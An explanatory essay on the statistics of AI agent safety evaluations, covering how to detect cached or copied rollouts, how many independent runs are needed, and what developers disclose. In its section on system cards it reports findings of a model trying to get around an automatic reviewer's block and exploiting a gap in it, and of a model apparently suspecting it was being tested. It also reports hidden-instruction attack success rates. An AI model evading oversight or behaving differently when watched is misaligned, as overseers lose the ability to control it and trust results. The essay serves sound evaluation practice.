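The next step is to remove timestamps and random IDs, which can make copies look different, and count the distinct trajectories for each scenario. Short responses can match even without caching. If two independent responses agree at each token with probability 99%, they match completely 61% of the time at 50 tokens, but only about twice in a billion at 2,000 tokens. A model that gives the same stock refusal 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it in all ten independent rollouts.

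Long trajectories that match word for word suggest a cache, a reused seed or greedy decoding on a deterministic engine. If the product also uses greedy decoding on a deterministic engine, the evaluator needs only one rollout per input.

Trajectories that differ overall can still share an opening, so the outsider should also find the first token at which each pair differs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of one model at temperature 1.0 typically diverged within a few tokens, so fifty rollouts that all agree for 3,000 tokens almost certainly share a stored or seeded opening. The point where rollouts normally diverge depends on the model and the prompt, so the best comparison is with a few fresh rollouts.

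Copying can also resume after the trajectories split. Suppose a coding agent hands part of its work to a helper agent, always with the same prompt. A response cache will give the helper the same reply in every rollout, however much the main histories differ. The outsider can detect this by grouping identical requests from different rollouts and checking whether their responses are also identical. Long, sampled replies should rarely match exactly.

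### Comparing the spread of outcomes

When only the safe and unsafe labels are available, they can still reveal copied rollouts. If 100 scenarios each fail 30% of the time, ten independent rollouts of one scenario all agree with probability 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or 2.8%. About three of the 100 scenarios should therefore show complete agreement, and agreement in all 100 suggests that the rollouts are copies. The overall scores of the ten epochs should also vary, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so ten identical scores would practically never occur by chance.

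However, 30 scenarios that always fail and 70 that never fail would produce the same labels as copied rollouts. *SaaS-Bench* reports that a model called Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of one task, and interprets this as a deterministic failure. That may be right, but an agent with an 80% chance of scoring 0.10 on each run would do so in all three runs about half the time.

To test whether repeated failures came from caching or a fixed seed, the evaluator can pick five scenarios in which every rollout failed and run each once more, with a new seed and an empty cache. An agent that always fails in these scenarios will fail all five again, while an agent with a true failure rate of 30% in each will do so only 0.24% of the time.

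Running a whole second batch, which shares no draws or stored responses with the first, also gives an estimate of the effective number of rollouts. The evaluator calculates two figures, averaging each over all scenarios:

- D is the share of pairs, with one rollout from each batch, whose labels differ.
- V is the squared difference between the two batches' failure rates.

For a claim about these scenarios, the ratio D/V estimates how many independent rollouts each batch is equivalent to. With a 30% failure rate, D is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If each batch has ten independent rollouts per scenario, V averages 0.042 and the ratio is 10. If the ten rollouts are copies of one another, V averages 0.42 and the ratio is 1. If they share an opening, the ratio falls between 1 and 10. The method also works when failure rates differ between scenarios.

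This check needs some failures. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate gives ten identical labels in 99% of scenarios even when the rollouts are independent, so D and V are both close to zero. In that case, the evaluator can apply the same calculation to a choice that does vary, such as whether the agent opened Quinn's file before the calendar. A ratio near 1 shows that the rollouts shared whatever decided that choice. A ratio near 10 is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the later decision about the meeting title also varied freely.

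### What to fix and what to vary at each stage

Reusing outputs is appropriate at only some stages of an evaluation, so an evaluator shouldn't carry one stage's settings into the next.

| Stage | Keep the same | Draw afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Building the judge | Stored transcripts | Repeated labels, to measure the judge's own noise |
| Debugging | The failing run's recording, or its seed and starting state | New rollouts once a repair is ready |
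| Comparing two versions | Scenarios, judge and, within each pair, the environment's random events | Random draws for each new pair |
| Estimating a failure rate | Agent version, deployed settings and judge | Model sampling and environment events, plus scenarios if the claim is about general use |

The judge stays fixed in the last two rows. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) also recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but is more flexible about prompts and settings. Measuring the most a model can do may require adapting the prompt to that model. The deployed prompt is the right one for measuring how often a model fails in use, even if another prompt works better.

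The network also asks evaluators to document each change they make while refining a test, and its effect. In a safety evaluation, this record shows which rollouts influenced the choice of prompt or judge. Those rollouts shouldn't count toward the final failure rate, for the same reason that a seed used in debugging can't confirm the fix. The final run should also start with the cache empty or turned off.

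### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some unusually large agent tests. It gives counts for several of them, so readers can calculate exact 95% intervals if they assume the rollouts were independent.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Number of runs | Unsafe results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated internal coding tasks | 54,218 tasks, one new final turn each | 34 (0.063%) | 0.043% to 0.088% |
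| UK AISI cyber test, rules silent on internet access | 499 | 60 (12.0%) | 9.3% to 15.2% |
| The same test, internet access ruled out | 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Apollo Research data-labeling task | 10,000 | 17 (0.17%) | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| The same task, with the harm of false labels explained | 20,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.018% |

In the coding test, OpenAI kept each earlier conversation fixed and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final turn. Astra received 34 serious flags and the older model 73. If the two models were never flagged on the same task, the gap is 3.8 standard errors (39/√107), and any overlap would make it more significant. The comparison is therefore strong, unless many of the tasks were closely related. But this is a form of prefix replay, with earlier conversations written by a mix of models. Astra's 0.063% rate therefore measures how often it goes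 wrong from those starting points, not how often it fails over complete rollouts of its own.

Apollo Research, an outside safety group, ran one simulated task 10,000 times. This measures the failure rate on that task precisely but gives almost no information about how the rate varies between tasks. Apollo gave the low rates little weight, partly because Astra's reasoning often showed that it suspected a test. For the UK AISI results, the card gives the number of samples but not how many different challenges they came from. If the 500 samples came from ten challenges with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information about such challenges in general as about 85 independent samples.

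For other agent tests, the card's text gives rates but no counts. After an automatic reviewer blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of rollouts and exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup in 0.3%. Astra never tried. A rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 rollouts. If Astra also had 286, its zero attempts support an upper limit of only about 1% on its true rate, compared with about 0.03% if it had 10,000.

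Readers also need rollout counts to judge comparisons. OpenAI reports that in simulated office work, Astra caused unintended outcomes 3.4% of the time, and 3.0% when its instructions told it when to ask for the user's approval. Detecting a difference that small 80% of the time would take about 30,000 independent rollouts under each condition, so without the counts, a reader can't tell whether the instructions helped Astra. Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, so the instructions clearly helped it if the test was even moderately large.

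The card usefully gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. For hidden instructions in web pages and files, it reports the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

The descriptions of the agent tests often give the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting, but not the seeds or whether a response cache was on. A failure rate at one effort level may not hold at another, and OpenAI's own tests use different levels. OpenAI reports results at maximum effort for its tests on blocked commands, but it ran the safety evaluations for its August updates to GPT-5.6 at the lowest deployed effort, to represent most usage.

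Settings are also easy to misreport. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best in a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Copying settings directly from the log into the published results would prevent such errors.

Summaries leave out much of this detail. Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior as "low" in its announcement and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. Google DeepMind summarizes its evaluation results in model cards and publishes the full results in separate safety reports.

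A rate reported to many decimal places still needs an uncertainty interval. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, extrapolating from conversations with an earlier model. Determining the last digit by counting violations directly would take about seven billion outputs.

For a reader to check an agent's failure rate, the evaluator needs to publish:

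- the number of scenarios, how the evaluator chose them, and the number of rollouts and distinct trajectories for each
- the model version, dates, temperature, reasoning effort, seeds and cache settings
- the number of failed, discarded and repeated rollouts
- the interval, and whether it covers only these scenarios or a wider population

If some scenarios have to stay secret, the evaluator can still publish the counts and let an outside reviewer see the log.

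### Official guidance on repeated runs

Government guidance supports repeated runs but generally lets the evaluator decide how many. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide, from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers language models and agents. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, it identifies two sources of variation, the sampling of answers and the choice of test items, but treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

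The Princeton researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and use five per task in their own work. Five runs are useful for finding inconsistency, since a scenario that fails 20% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five runs. But five clean runs can't establish that a scenario is safe, because they only show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 45%.

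NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication, applies statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, separating the sources of variation and estimating how hard each question is. If an evaluator publishes only an average score, others cannot do the same analysis.

The international network, whose members include the UK and the US, advises evaluators to use enough items and trials for adequate statistical power within their budget. Its guidance formally excludes agent evaluations and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although the network says many of the practices apply to agents. A safety test of an agent usually falls under both exclusions.

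The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes further by committing developers who sign it to rigorous evaluations of their most advanced models and to computing budgets that allow for re-runs. Its examples of rigor include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeating evaluations under different conditions, but it sets no minimum number of rollouts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, developers can comply with the underlying law in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce that law from August 2026.

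The code defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A cached rerun would meet that definition, so an evaluator should demonstrate reproducibility with fresh rollouts.

Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help officials understand what the model did, but they are unlikely to expose copying. With 50 scenarios and 20 rollouts of each, five random rollouts include at least two from the same scenario only 18% of the time. The office can ask for more samples, and all 20 rollouts of a few randomly chosen scenarios would be much more revealing than another hundred drawn at random from all the scenarios.

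### The cost of fresh rollouts

The main objection to independent rollouts is their price. The 60,000 coding rollouts by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. Much of that is probably the growing history, which an agent resends to the model at every step. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Claude Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If 95% of the tokens are input, a rollout of that size would cost about $5. If the provider's prompt cache also supplies 90% of the input at a tenth of the price, the cost would fall to about $2.

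| Limit supported by a clean result | Rollouts | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $600 | $1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $60,000 | $150,000 |

These rough figures cover only model use. Other agents may need far more or far fewer tokens, and the environments, the judge and any human review cost extra. Still, a company about to release an agent to thousands of customers can afford a limit of 0.1%, though perhaps a university group testing ten agents can't.

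Time is less of an obstacle, because independent rollouts can run in parallel. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks. At that speed, 2,995 rollouts would take about 2,000 hours one after another, or 20 hours with a hundred running at once. Apollo tested Astra for three days in total, and its results include 30,000 runs of a single task.

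Copying rollouts saves money only by collecting less evidence. Prompt caching, sequential tests and, in comparisons, shared environment events are better ways to save money. The international network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. A small test can be sound if the evaluator's claim is equally modest. An evaluator who can afford only 300 rollouts can run 300 different scenarios once each and, if none fails, report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate.
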